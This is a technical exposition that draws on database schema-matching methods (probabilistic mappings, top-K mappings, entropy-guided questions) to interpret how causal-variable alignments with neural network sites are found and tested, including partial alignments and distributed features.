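An even split between two sites is ambiguous in another way. Both sites may hold copies of the variable, each may hold a fragment of it, or one may hold the variable while the other only has a similar signature. The weights can be the same in all three cases, so the researcher needs further swaps to tell them apart.

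## Keeping several database mappings with probabilities

Sadinle's method gives every matching a probability, but anyone using the linked data still has to pick one matching or combine the answers from several. Dong, Halevy and Yu (2007), in *Data Integration with Uncertainty*, worked out how to combine the answers when the uncertain matches are between columns. A researcher with several alignments that pass every test can treat them in much the same way.

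### A mailing address with three possible sources

A probabilistic mapping between two tables is a set

$$\{(m_1, p_1), \dots, (m_l, p_l)\},$$

where each $m_i$ is a different one-to-one mapping between their columns and the probabilities $p_i$ add up to 1. A mapping may leave some columns without a partner.

In the paper's example, the source table has columns for a person's name, email address, current address and permanent address. The target table has a column called "mailing address", and a matching tool proposes three mappings. The table shows which source column each mapping uses and the mailing address it gives for each of two people.

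| Mapping | Probability | Source of "mailing address" | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $m_1$ | 0.5 | current address | Mountain View | Sunnyvale |
| $m_2$ | 0.4 | permanent address | Sunnyvale | Sunnyvale |
| $m_3$ | 0.1 | email address | alice@ | bob@ |

Suppose a user asks for all mailing addresses. Under the by-table reading, one mapping is right for the whole table, but nobody knows which. The probability of an answer is the total probability of the mappings that produce it. Sunnyvale gets 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, Mountain View gets 0.5, and each email address gets 0.1.

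Under the by-tuple reading ("tuple" is the database term for a row), the right mapping may differ from person to person. This is plausible here, because some people receive mail at their current address and others at their permanent one. If the rows are independent, Alice's mailing address is Sunnyvale with probability 0.4 and Bob's with probability 0.9, so the probability that Sunnyvale belongs on the list is

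$$1 - (1 - 0.4)(1 - 0.9) = 0.94.$$

Mountain View stays at 0.5, because only Alice's row can produce it.

The difference is small here but can become large. If the table instead had ten people with the same two addresses as Alice, Sunnyvale would have a probability of 0.4 by table and 0.994 by tuple. Dong and colleagues don't favor either reading, since the right one depends on what the columns mean.

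### The cost of an answer

To compute by-table answers, the system runs the query once under each mapping and adds up the probabilities. This takes time polynomial in the size of the data and the mappings.

By-tuple answers can take far longer to compute, because each row can have its own mapping. With three mappings and 100 rows, there are about $5 \times 10^{47}$ combinations. Dong and colleagues proved that computing the probabilities is #P-complete in the size of the data, which puts it among the hard counting problems with no known fast algorithm. Finding which answers are possible, without their probabilities, takes only polynomial time.

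Many by-tuple queries remain easy to answer. The mailing-address query involves only one uncertain table, so the system can handle each row separately and combine the results with the formula above. Queries that join two uncertain tables are harder. Suppose a second table lists high-tech cities, Mountain View and Sunnyvale each belong on it with probability 0.8, and a user asks whether anyone lives in a high-tech city. Adding the probabilities for the two cities gives 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.152, which can't be a probability. The correct value is 0.864. The sum is too high because it double-counts the cases where both cities satisfy the query.

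Dong and colleagues show that storing only the probability of each pair of columns, instead of whole mappings, is enough only for queries that use a single uncertain column. Alignments have the same problem. Suppose two variables are each equally likely to be in site s1 or site s2. They might always be in different sites or always in the same one, and each variable-site pair would have probability 0.5 in both cases. But swapping s1 alone changes exactly one variable in the first case, and both or neither in the second. A researcher who wants to predict the effects of interventions therefore needs probabilities for whole alignments.

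### Answers that hold under every mapping

Some answers don't depend on which mapping is right. All three mappings match the name columns the same way, so a query for names returns Alice and Bob with certainty.

An answer can also be certain when the mappings disagree about which column to use. Suppose someone rules out $m_3$ because a parcel can't be sent to an email address. The correct column could still be either current or permanent address, but Sunnyvale is now certain to be on the list because both of Bob's addresses are there.

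For the other answers, the system can return a ranked list with probabilities. It often doesn't need to run every mapping to find the top of the list. After the system runs $m_1$ and $m_2$, Sunnyvale has a probability of at least 0.9 and no other answer can exceed 0.6, so the system can return Sunnyvale as the most likely answer without running $m_3$.

The ranking of answers is reliable only if the probabilities are accurate. Dong and colleagues warn that schema matchers produce scores for ranking candidates, not true probabilities. In a longer version of the paper, they point to follow-up work that builds probabilistic mappings automatically from such scores. Finding the answers common to all mappings doesn't require probabilities, but those answers are reliable only if the set includes the right mapping. A single implausible mapping, like $m_3$, can also remove an otherwise certain answer.

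### The ten best mappings

Matching tools usually return only their best mapping. To get alternatives, *Managing Uncertainty in Schema Matching with Top-K Schema Mappings* (Gal, 2006) has the matcher produce its K best mappings, which differ from each other in at least one pair. Algorithms for ranking assignments, the first of which dates from 1968, can find these mappings without listing every possible one.

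Gal's example matches the registration forms of two dating sites. The best mapping contains seven pairs, and the first four in the table are correct.

| Pair in the best mapping | Similarity | Share of the ten best mappings |
|---|---|---|
| Country – country | 0.59 | 100% |
| Birth year – birth year | 0.49 | 100% |
| Birth month – birth month | 0.68 | 100% |
| Birth day – birth day | 0.70 | 100% |
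| US state – "I am a" | 0.11 | 60% |
| First agreement checkbox – image button | 0.40 | 50% |
| Second agreement checkbox – "Join now" checkbox | 0.50 | at most 50% |

Only the correct pairs appear in all ten mappings, so stability distinguishes them from the wrong ones. No similarity cutoff can do this, because the wrong checkbox pair scores slightly higher than the correct birth-year pair.

A pair is stable when replacing it would lower the total score a lot. The two agreement checkboxes have identical scores for every field on the other site, so exchanging them leaves the total unchanged, and each is matched to the image button in five of the ten mappings. The two eye columns earlier were tied in the same way.

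In tests on 43 pairs of web forms, keeping only stable pairs raised precision (the share of proposed pairs that are correct) by up to 25.6% with the better of two matchers. It lowered recall (the share of correct pairs found) by up to 8%. But the approach assumes that higher-scoring mappings tend to be more accurate, and it was useless when Gal replaced the similarities with random numbers. A consistent error in the scores would also produce stable wrong pairs, much as forced transport chose the same useless layer of Gemma in every run.

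A list of the ten best alignments would probably be less informative if the sites are subspaces. The best subspace has infinitely many slight rotations, so the top ten would all be nearly the same site. A researcher would need to require larger differences between sites, for instance by penalizing overlap with those already found, as Chen and colleagues did with circuits.

### Which question to ask next

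Once there is a set of candidates, the next step is to find out which of them is right with as few questions as possible. Feng, Li and Zhang (2024), in *Prompt-Matcher*, collect candidate mappings from several matching programs and ask GPT-4 whether individual pairs of columns match. They measure the uncertainty of the set by its entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

and choose the questions that are expected to reduce it most.

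One of their examples has three candidate mappings between two employee tables, with probabilities of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20, which gives an entropy of 1.44 bits. The table shows how much three possible questions would reduce this entropy on average.

| Pair to ask about | Mappings that contain it | Probability | Reduction if answers are always right | Reduction if 80% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
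| Email – email address | all three | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Address – home address | first and second | 0.80 | 0.72 bits | 0.18 bits |
| Name – first and last name | first and third | 0.75 | 0.81 bits | 0.21 bits |

Asking about email is pointless because it is the same in every candidate mapping. The best question is about names, since its answer is the hardest to predict. If the model's answer is that the names match, and its answers are right 80% of the time, the probability of the first mapping rises from 0.55 to 0.68 and that of the second falls from 0.25 to 0.08. A wrong answer would therefore lower the probability of the right mapping without reducing it to zero.

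Choosing the best group of questions within a budget is NP-hard, so Feng and colleagues use a greedy algorithm that comes within a guaranteed factor of the best choice. In 16 experiments, the method ranked the best candidate first 12 times and in the top two 14 times.

In one of the failed experiments, GPT-4 answered only 21 of 37 questions correctly. In another, it answered 54 of 55 correctly, but those answers couldn't lead to a good mapping because even the best candidate had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of only 0.169.

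### Confidence and abstention in newer matchers

Language models now often do the matching. The survey *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (2026) divides these matchers into five kinds, including those that rely on a prompt alone, those that retrieve extra context and those that combine several models.

A language model's confidence in a match is hard to measure. Buss, Safari and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Scalable Schema Mapping using Large Language Models*, note that reordering a table's columns can change a model's output. They use this by asking the same question several times with the columns reordered, different sample values, or the two tables swapped, and treating a match that keeps appearing as more credible. They also doubt that the confidence a model states is a true probability, so they compute a score from its output logits instead. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based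 Entity Matching* (2025) reviews earlier evidence that language models are often overconfident.

Disagreement between runs can also show which matches are worth the cost of a closer check. In *No Fixed Configuration Is Best*, Kirlik, Zheng and Sriram (2026) ran a matcher built on Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and cheap model, with two settings. One searched for each column's match in a single target table and the tables linked to it, while the other searched all the target tables. The first answers differed on 26% of the columns, and a much stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2, chose between the candidates for those columns only.

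| Method | Correct first answers | Cost relative to the restricted search |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted search | 75.7% | 1.0 |
| Search of all tables | 83.1% | 1.1 |
| Answer chosen by stated rule on confidence | 87.4% | 2.0 |
| Answer chosen by the stronger model | 91.5% | 5.9 |

The confidence rule keeps the restricted search's answer unless the other search is more confident by a set margin. It works fairly well on average, but a wrong match can have higher confidence than the right one. For a column holding a customer's home currency, the wrong match had a confidence of 0.726 and the right one 0.699.

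Much of the gain from the stronger model comes from checking the disputed columns again. When given only the candidates from the search of all tables, it still reached 89.5%. For about 8% of columns, neither setting's first answer was right. The two settings can also agree on a wrong answer, in which case the stronger model never checks the column.

The matcher can also abstain, reporting that the column has no match if the confidence of its best candidate is below a threshold. But low confidence can also mean that two candidates look equally good, and then "possible link" would be a better result. When Kirlik and colleagues showed the stronger model only the restricted candidates, it answered in 65 of 816 cases that none of them fit, so a matcher can sometimes detect that the right answer is missing.

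### Three alignments and two tests

A researcher can handle alignments similarly by keeping every alignment that passes, reporting the predictions they share, and then running the intervention for which their predictions differ most. Interventions have an advantage over questions to a language model because they test the network itself.

Suppose a researcher studying hierarchical equality has two sites, s1 and s2, and three alignments. The "straight" alignment puts $z_{WX}$ in s1 and $z_{YZ}$ in s2, the "crossed" one does the reverse, and the "shared" one puts both variables in s1. So far, the researcher has only tested replacing the values at both sites at once with values from the same source input. All three alignments pass, because under each one the network should then give the same output as it does for the source input. Suppose their probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, respectively.

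Two new tests are available, both of which swap only s1 into the base (1, 1, 2, 2).

| Alignment | Probability | Output with source (1, 2, 3, 4) | Output with source (1, 2, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Crossed | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected reduction in entropy | | 0.72 bits | 0.88 bits |

The source (1, 2, 3, 3) is the better first test because it splits the probability more evenly, 0.7 to 0.3. If the output is 1, only the crossed alignment is left. If it is 0, the straight and shared alignments remain, with probabilities of 0.71 and 0.29, and the other test separates them. This order takes 1.7 tests on average, compared with 1.8 for the reverse.

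If the first test outputs 0, then under both remaining alignments, swapping s1 should flip the output whenever the source changes only $z_{WX}$. A researcher who only wants to make that change doesn't need the second test, just as a user can learn that Sunnyvale is on the list without knowing which address column is right.

In a real network, a swap may fail for reasons unrelated to the alignment, so the researcher should test many pairs of each kind and update the probabilities instead of discarding an alignment after one failure. If the test is right 90% of the time, an output of 0 leaves the crossed alignment with a probability of about 0.05.

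Some alignments will always tie. For example, if s1 held the final output instead of both equalities, swapping it would also produce the source's output every time. No swap of s1 or s2 can separate that alignment from the shared one, so the researcher should merge the two before assigning probabilities to avoid counting the same set of predictions twice. Separating them would require dividing s1 into smaller sites.

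All of this assumes that one alignment holds for every input, as in the by-table reading. A network could instead use different sites for different inputs, as in the by-tuple reading.

### Certifying that the remaining models agree

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of elimination to guarantee that the remaining candidate models agree on every permitted intervention up to a chosen cost. The procedure starts with every candidate that fits the observed data. It runs a permitted intervention within that cost on which at least two candidates disagree, discards those that predicted the wrong result, and repeats until no such intervention is left.

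If the true model was in the original set and the answers are exact, every remaining candidate correctly predicts the result of every permitted intervention up to that cost, including those nobody ran. This is because the true model is never eliminated and the remaining candidates all agree on these results. With N candidates, the procedure needs at most N − 1 interventions, because each one eliminates at least one candidate.

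By default, the procedure picks the intervention that separates two candidates with the smallest change to the observed input. For alignments, it could instead pick the separating intervention that stays closest to the network's natural activations, although staying close doesn't rule out a hidden pathway.

Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the procedure on networks that take three handwritten digits as input. The first digit determines whether the left or the right one counts, and the correct output is 1 if the chosen digit is at least 5. In the observed images, large digits are close to red and small ones close to green, so a network could use either shape or color. Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' outputs differed from the shape-based answer 26% of the time.

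The procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to certify what a network responded to. The researchers then checked each certificate against every permitted intervention. The certificate was correct within the chosen tolerance in all 1,728 runs in which the true model was among the candidates.

Three networks with a bypass gave very different results. Every candidate model assumed that a certain unit determined which digit mattered, but these networks used a separate pathway, so setting the unit had no effect. The procedure only tests predictions on which the candidates disagree, so it never checked this shared mistake. At the highest cost limit, 97% of the runs that allowed interventions on the unit ended with a false certificate.

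The small example can fail in the same way. Suppose both variables are in s2, an alignment the researcher didn't consider. Swapping s1 then changes nothing, so the test with source (1, 2, 3, 3) gives 1. Only the crossed alignment remains, and the researcher stops with the wrong answer. Running the other test would reveal the mistake, because the crossed alignment predicts 0 and the network gives 1.

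This risk is larger in language models. The digit networks had one unit for each digit, and Khanzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that a variable spread over many neurons would first need a learned alignment. Running DAS ten times gives ten of infinitely many candidates, so agreement among them guarantees nothing about the alignments the search missed.

Random checks offer some protection because they also test predictions on which the candidates agree. In the bypass networks, twenty random interventions exposed 69% of the false certificates. If the shared predictions are wrong for a fraction ρ of the permitted interventions, about $\ln(1/\beta)/\rho$ random checks will find an error with probability 1 − β. A 95% chance of finding an error takes about 60 checks if the shared predictions are wrong for 5% of interventions, and about 300 if they are wrong for 1%.

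## Matches that hold for some inputs only

An alignment can be right for some inputs and wrong for others, just as the right column for a mailing address can differ from person to person under the by-tuple reading. IIA averages over all inputs, so a score of 0.78 doesn't show where the match fails. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li Puyin, Jiyuan Tan and colleagues look for the inputs on which an alignment works, then use the failures to improve the causal model.

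### From pairs to groups

The method uses only inputs that the network answers correctly, so that ordinary mistakes don't count against the explanation.

1. Take two inputs and swap the site in both directions, from the first into the second and from the second into the first. The pair is interchange-consistent if the causal model predicts both outputs.
2. Draw a graph with the inputs as points and a line between every two consistent inputs.
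3. Search for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs have a line (a density of 0.98). Set it aside and search the remaining inputs for another.
4. Train a classifier to predict an input's group from its features.

Finding the largest group is NP-hard, so the search is greedy. It starts from each of the ten inputs with the most lines, keeps adding the input that leaves the density highest, and stops when the next addition would lower the density below 0.98.

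An earlier version of the idea required every pair of inputs in a group to be consistent. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, ran about seven million swaps at one site in BERT for a variable that recorded which of two words was more general. They found fully consistent groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 inputs out of 2,678. A single failed swap can keep an input out of such a group, so Puyin and colleagues allow a few failures.

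### Recovering the missing variables in a logic task

The main example is a GPT-2 small model trained on sequences of six tokens, $t_0$ to $t_5$. Three comparisons determine the answer: $o_1$ is true if $t_2 \neq t_4$, $o_2$ if $t_0 \neq t_5$, and $o_3$ if $t_1 = t_3$. Each is true half the time. The correct output is

$$o_5 = (o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3,$$

and the model gets it right 99.7% of the time. Puyin and colleagues deliberately started with a causal model that contained only the output, $o_5$. DAS found a near-perfect site for it at the last token, and another at position 77 in layer 7 with an IIA of about 0.78.

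They then built the graph for the weaker site. The main group consisted of inputs on which $o_4$, defined as "$o_1$ and $o_2$", is false. On those inputs $o_5$ equals $o_3$, so a site that carries only $o_3$ looks as if it carries the output. The table shows what happens when a researcher swaps the site, assuming it carries exactly $o_3$.

| $o_4$ in base | $o_4$ in source | Network's output | Prediction for $o_5$ | Agreement |
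|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | source's $o_3$ | source's $o_3$ | always |
| true | true | true | true | always |
| true | false | true | source's $o_3$ | half the time |
| false | true | source's $o_3$ | true | half the time |

Since $o_4$ is true in a quarter of the inputs, the expected IIA is 13/16, or 0.81, close to the observed 0.78. A site with no effect would score 0.53. The site could not have carried $o_5$, because GPT-2 processes tokens from left to right and position 77 comes before $t_5$, which the output depends on.

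The split suggested that the causal model lacked $o_4$, so the team added it and repeated the procedure. Using DAS, they found a near-perfect site for $o_4$ at position 81 in layer 7 and a weaker one at position 78 in layer 5. The graph for the weaker site again split into two groups, and $o_1$ was false throughout the main group. The team concluded that $o_4$ should be divided into $o_1$ and $o_2$, which completes the formula.

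The second round is less convincing than the first. When $o_1$ is false, $o_4$ is also false, so swaps within the main group should change nothing, and even a site with no effect would pass the test. If the site carries $o_1$, it should stand in for $o_4$ whenever $o_2$ is true, so we would expect the groups to differ in $o_2$ instead. A separate DAS search for $o_1$ provides better evidence, because it found $o_1$ at the same position and layer.

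Puyin and colleagues also conclude that the network doesn't use the equivalent formula "($o_1$ or $o_3$) and ($o_2$ or $o_3$)". The near-perfect site for $o_4$ supports this, and searching the same network for "$o_1$ or $o_3$" would test it more directly.

### Questions about the middle of a list

The second experiment adapts a task from *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025). A prompt lists facts such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question about who filled the cup. The positional hypothesis is that the model finds the relevant fact's position in the list and retrieves the name from that position.

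Puyin and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B-Instruct with ten facts, by swapping all the activations at the last token in layer 15. Only 24% of the pairs were consistent, but the main group consisted mostly of prompts that asked about one of the first three facts or the last one. The other prompts mostly asked about the fourth to the ninth. Pairs in which both prompts ask about one of those four positions make up only 16% of all pairs, so the match can be very good inside the group even when few pairs are consistent overall.

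Two classifiers then predicted which new prompts belonged to the main group.

| Features used by the classifier | IIA in the predicted group | Consistent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the fact | 90% | 81% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 98% | 97% |

The share of consistent pairs is lower than the IIA because a pair has to pass in both directions. The position takes four values within the group, so a site with no effect would have an IIA of only about 25%. The better result with the model's own features suggests that position alone doesn't determine where the hypothesis holds. A classifier can raise its IIA by rejecting more inputs, so researchers should report what share it accepts.

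Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already found the same pattern by hand, and explain what happens in the middle of the list. They designed pairs of inputs for which three possible mechanisms predict different answers. For example, in the base input, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the source input, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves.

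| What the swap copies from the source | Answer on the base |
|---|---|
| The position of the fact (second) | jam |
| The person in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer (pie) | pie |
| Nothing the model uses | tea |

With lists of 20 facts, position almost fully determined the answer at the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. There the other two mechanisms mainly determined the answer, and many of the remaining answers came from positions close to the predicted one. A causal model that adds up all three signals predicted probabilities with an average similarity of 0.95 to the language model's own, where 1 means identical. Position alone scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 scored by giving every answer the same probability.

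Other variables largely explain the prompts outside the main group, so these prompts are not just failures. Because the three signals add together, the boundary between the groups is gradual, although the graph search draws a sharp one.

### Groups in which the variable never changes

In the third experiment, Puyin and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for a representation of the language spoken in a city. They used a version of DAS that trains a subspace to change the city's language but leave its country, continent and time zone unchanged. On held-out pairs the IIA was only 14.3%, and about 10% of the pairs in the graph were consistent. The search found a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. A classifier reproduced the groups with 90% accuracy. The team concluded that the subspace separates a few large language clusters but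 doesn't represent language in general.

There is a simpler explanation. Swapping the language variable between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer unchanged, so a site with no effect would pass every test within that group. The cities that share each language would form a perfect group for such a site, and the search would tend to find the largest groups first. The overall scores may reflect little more than how often two cities in the data share a language.

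Geiger, Richardson and Potts recognized this problem in 2020 and required each group to contain both values of the variable. Reporting sensitivity separately for each group serves the same purpose, because a group with only one language has no pairs on which to measure sensitivity.

### Different causal models for different inputs

If one causal model fits only some inputs, another may fit the rest. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. They considered that a layer might still hold the three numbers separately, or might hold a partial sum such as X + Y, or the full sum. If the base input is (4, 2, 8) and the source input is (3, 9, 7), replacing the base's X + Y with the source's changes 6 to 12, and the output should be 20.

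DAS could locate X, Y and Z separately up to layer 4, but only their full sum by layer 11. Between those layers, every partial description had an intermediate score. Pîslar and colleagues inferred that a layer is in different states for different inputs, so they divided the inputs among several causal models.

A combined model assigns each input to one of several causal models. Its faithfulness is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) within the groups of inputs assigned to each model, and its strength is the share of inputs assigned to a model with real internal structure. The remaining inputs go to a trivial model that stores only the final answer. The trivial model always has a perfect IIA but explains nothing, so assigning more inputs to it can raise faithfulness but lowers strength. The researcher sets a minimum IIA, and the method then greedily assigns as many inputs as possible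 to the more informative models.

In layer 7 of the addition network, combinations of models covered more inputs than single models when the required IIA was between 0.9 and 1. At 0.8, both covered about the same share. The second task was to evaluate expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", which have 64 possible inputs. In layer 10, no single model in the reported comparisons covered more than half of the inputs with an IIA of 1. One combination covered 75% and another 88%.

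The 75% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because two sites with no effect could reach it. The combination behind it uses X for some inputs and X′, which is X after applying any "not" directly in front of it, for others. X is true in 32 of the 64 inputs, and swapping X among those should change nothing, so a site with no effect covers all 32 perfectly. X′ is false in 16 of the remaining inputs, and a second site with no effect covers those, bringing the total to 48 of 64, or 75%. The 88% result is better evidence because two such sites could not cover that much. A site with no effect would also have an overall IIA of 0.75 for X, so a threshold of 0.8 excludes very little.

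Addition is a stricter test, since only a tenth of the inputs share any given value of X. But in both tasks Pîslar and colleagues score only swaps between inputs in the same group. The combined model doesn't define an output when the base and source belong to different groups.

### Groups chosen after seeing the results

If researchers pick the inputs on which an alignment worked and then score it on those same inputs, the score is bound to be high. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, or "double dipping". In one of its examples, researchers find no overall change in a population of neurons, so they split the neurons by initial activity and then find a significant difference between the halves.

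Graph searches can find groups even in pure noise. If each pair of the 2,678 inputs in the BERT experiment had an independent one-half chance of being consistent, the graph would very likely still contain groups of 17 in which every pair was consistent. But Geiger, Richardson and Potts calculated that the expected number of such groups larger than 20 would be below one in a hundred million, so this kind of noise can't explain their group of 98.

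The classifier provides a more general check of whether the groups came from chance successes. If they did, nothing about a new input would predict its group. In the logic task, classifiers trained on the truth values of $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$, or on sparse autoencoder features, could predict the groups of held-out inputs. Their accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline of about 75%, the accuracy of always guessing the larger group, because $o_4$ is false for about three quarters of the inputs.

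The most useful number is the IIA among new inputs that the classifier accepts, as in the list experiment. The researcher should set these inputs aside before building the graph, because otherwise swaps involving them help to determine the groups. Athey and Imbens (2015), in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, recommend the same separation for finding groups of people who respond differently to a treatment. They call an estimate "honest" if it uses one sample to define the groups and another to measure the effect within them. In simulations, confidence intervals contained the true effect substantially more often when the estimates were honest.

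Trying several sites, densities or numbers of groups and reporting the best is a further selection. To correct for this, Asiaee suggests giving each interval an error rate of δ/K, where K is the number of candidates and δ is the total error rate.

Testing on held-out inputs doesn't catch every false match. A classifier can accurately recognize English-speaking cities even if the site it reads has no effect on the model's output. Matches that rely on hidden pathways can also pass the test. Sutter and colleagues found a subspace in Llama-3.1-8B that appeared to control carrying in two-digit addition, but removing it lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%.

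### What an intermediate score can mean

As before, the first baseline for an intermediate IIA is the score of a site that does nothing, which is 0.53 for $o_5$ in the logic task, 0.75 for X in the 64 expressions, and about 0.10 for position in a list of ten.

If the score is clearly above this baseline, there are at least three possible reasons why it isn't higher.

| Reason | Where the swaps fail | Next step |
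|---|---|---|
| The site carries a related variable | Where the two variables predict different outputs | Test the other variable on all pairs |
| The match holds for some inputs only | Where the base or source is outside a recognizable group | State the condition and test it on new inputs |
| Noise | In no pattern that the available features predict | Report the score without a condition |

Noise here can arise when a swap moves the activations almost far enough to change the answer, so that small details of each input determine whether it succeeds. It doesn't mean that repeating the same swap gives a different result.

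The graph helps to recognize when swaps fail at random. For 500 inputs from the logic task, a site that carries only $o_3$ has an IIA of 0.81. About 72% of the pairs are consistent, and 375 inputs form a perfect group. If the same number of swaps failed at random, about 66% of the pairs would still be consistent, but the largest perfect group would have only about 20 inputs.

Swaps between groups of inputs are needed to tell whether a site carries a variable on only some inputs or carries a related variable instead. Tests within the group where $o_4$ is false can't separate $o_3$ from $o_5$, but a swap from a source where $o_4$ is true can. DAS located $o_3$ at position 77 in layer 7, the same site that had seemed to carry $o_5$ on most inputs. It is better to report that the site carries $o_3$ than that it carries $o_5$ when $o_4$ is false, because the first description also predicts the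 results of swaps between groups. In the list task, none of the three variables predicts the answers on its own, so a researcher who reports position as the variable should add that this holds mainly for the first few facts and the last.

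## One variable spread over several features

One database may store a person's name in a single column, while another has separate columns for first and last names. A one-to-one rule like Jaro's can't represent this match. *iMAP* (Dhamankar, Lee and colleagues, 2004) describes a program that searches for such combinations of columns. A variable in a network can also be spread over several features, and then the researcher has to find out which features they are and how they work together.

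### Searching for combinations of columns

Two tables have a limited number of column pairs but an unlimited number of formulas that could combine their columns. In one example with two real-estate databases, "agent-address" is the city and state joined, and "list-price" is price × (1 + fee-rate). iMAP divides the search for formulas among specialized searchers. One joins text columns, another tries simple arithmetic, and others handle dates, units and categories.

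1. Train a classifier to recognize values of the target column, such as "agent-address".
2. Apply it to each source column. The column's score is the average probability that its values belong to the target.
3. Keep the k best columns, join each of them to every other column, and score the results in the same way.
4. Keep the k best candidates so far and repeat until the top score stops improving by a set amount.

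Other parts of the program then rescore the candidates, for instance by comparing column names, and rule out combinations that make no sense.

The team tested iMAP on databases about houses, groceries, cricket and personal finance. The table shows its accuracy on matches that combine or convert columns.

| | Databases share some records | No shared records |
|---|---|---|
| Top candidate exactly right | 50–86% | 27–58% |
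| Top candidate uses the right columns | 73–86% | 36–75% |

Shared records help because iMAP can check a formula on the same house in both databases. Many of its errors involved small components, such as leaving the apartment number out of an address or wrongly adding a one-digit agent number.

Another error, closer to the problem in networks, occurred when the number of rooms in a house was the sum of four columns but the arithmetic searcher stopped at three terms. One of its best formulas was bathrooms + bedrooms + 2 × dining rooms. This presumably fitted well because most houses had as many living rooms as dining rooms, but it would fail on a house with two living rooms and one dining room. Dhamankar and colleagues limited the searcher to simple formulas when there were no shared records, because a wider search would probably have found wrong formulas that fitted the data, a risk that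 powerful alignment maps also carry.

### Joint codes, copies and splits by context

A formula like "first name + last name" specifies both which columns to use and how to combine them, but a list of the features that carry a variable leaves open at least three ways the features could combine. Suppose a network outputs a variable V that takes values from 0 to 3, and two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, carry V.

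- In a joint code, the network needs both parts. For example, $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the two binary digits of V, and the output is $2f_1 + f_2$.
- With redundant copies, each feature holds V. Suppose the network outputs the larger of the two.
- In a split by context, different features carry V for different inputs. For example, $f_1$ holds V when the input is a question, $f_2$ holds V when it is a statement, and the other feature is 0. The output is $f_1 + f_2$.

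The table shows the output after each swap when V is 1 in the base and 2 in the source.

| Case | Base $(f_1, f_2)$ | Source $(f_1, f_2)$ | Swap $f_1$ | Swap $f_2$ | Swap both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint code | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Redundant copies | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Split, two questions | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Split, two statements | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
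| Split, statement as base, question as source | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Swapping both features always gives 2, so this test can confirm that the pair carries V but not how. The single swaps are more informative. In the joint code they produce values that neither input has, with copies either swap is enough, and in a split only one works. But the last row is identical to the first, so a researcher who pairs questions with statements could mistake a split for a joint code, and should also compare inputs from the same context. If the contexts are unknown, a reasonable start is to sort the inputs by which feature is active.

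### When the swaps don't separate the cases

The result of a swap also depends on its direction. If V is 2 in the base and 1 in the source, swapping one copy leaves the output at 2, because the other copy still holds the larger value. Only swapping both gives 1, so the copies look like parts of a joint code.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes the same asymmetry for logic gates. When both inputs start out the same, changing one can turn "A or B" on but not off, as with the neurons u and v earlier, whereas it can turn "A and B" off but not on. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves more generally that copying activations from a corrupted run into a normal one can't find all the inputs to an "or", and that copying in the opposite direction can't find all the inputs to an "and". Either direction finds all the inputs to a component that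 adds them up.

Testing both directions solves this problem but leaves a question of definition. Suppose A and B both equal the same true-or-false variable on every input, and the network computes "A and B". Each feature is a full copy of the variable, yet the network outputs "true" only when both are true. A researcher should therefore report both whether each feature carries the value and whether the network can do without that feature, because these are separate questions.

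A narrow choice of inputs can also hide a feature's role. If V is 1 or 3 on every input, then $f_2$ is always 1 in the joint code, so swapping $f_1$ alone works every time and $f_2$ seems to do nothing.

Copies outside the tested pair can also hide an effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines this in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. After the researchers removed the main attention heads that supply the name, a group of backup heads roughly tripled its contribution to the right answer, from 0.57 to 1.68. The model's preference for the right name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, so anyone who tested only the main heads could wrongly conclude that they hardly matter.

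Some recoveries of this kind happen without a backup copy. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) finds that some heads work against the main heads even in the intact model. Suppose a main head adds 3 to the score and an opposing head subtracts half of that. Removing the main head also removes what the opposing head responds to, so the score drops by 1.5 instead of 3. This looks like a backup repairing half the damage, although no other head holds a copy.

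Removing features can provide a further test. Let r be the effect of removing two features together, divided by the sum of the effects of removing each alone. If the features contribute independently, r is 1. If the network needs both, removing either one has the same effect as removing both, so r is 0.5. If each can fully replace the other, removing one has no effect and removing both has a large effect, so r is far above 1.

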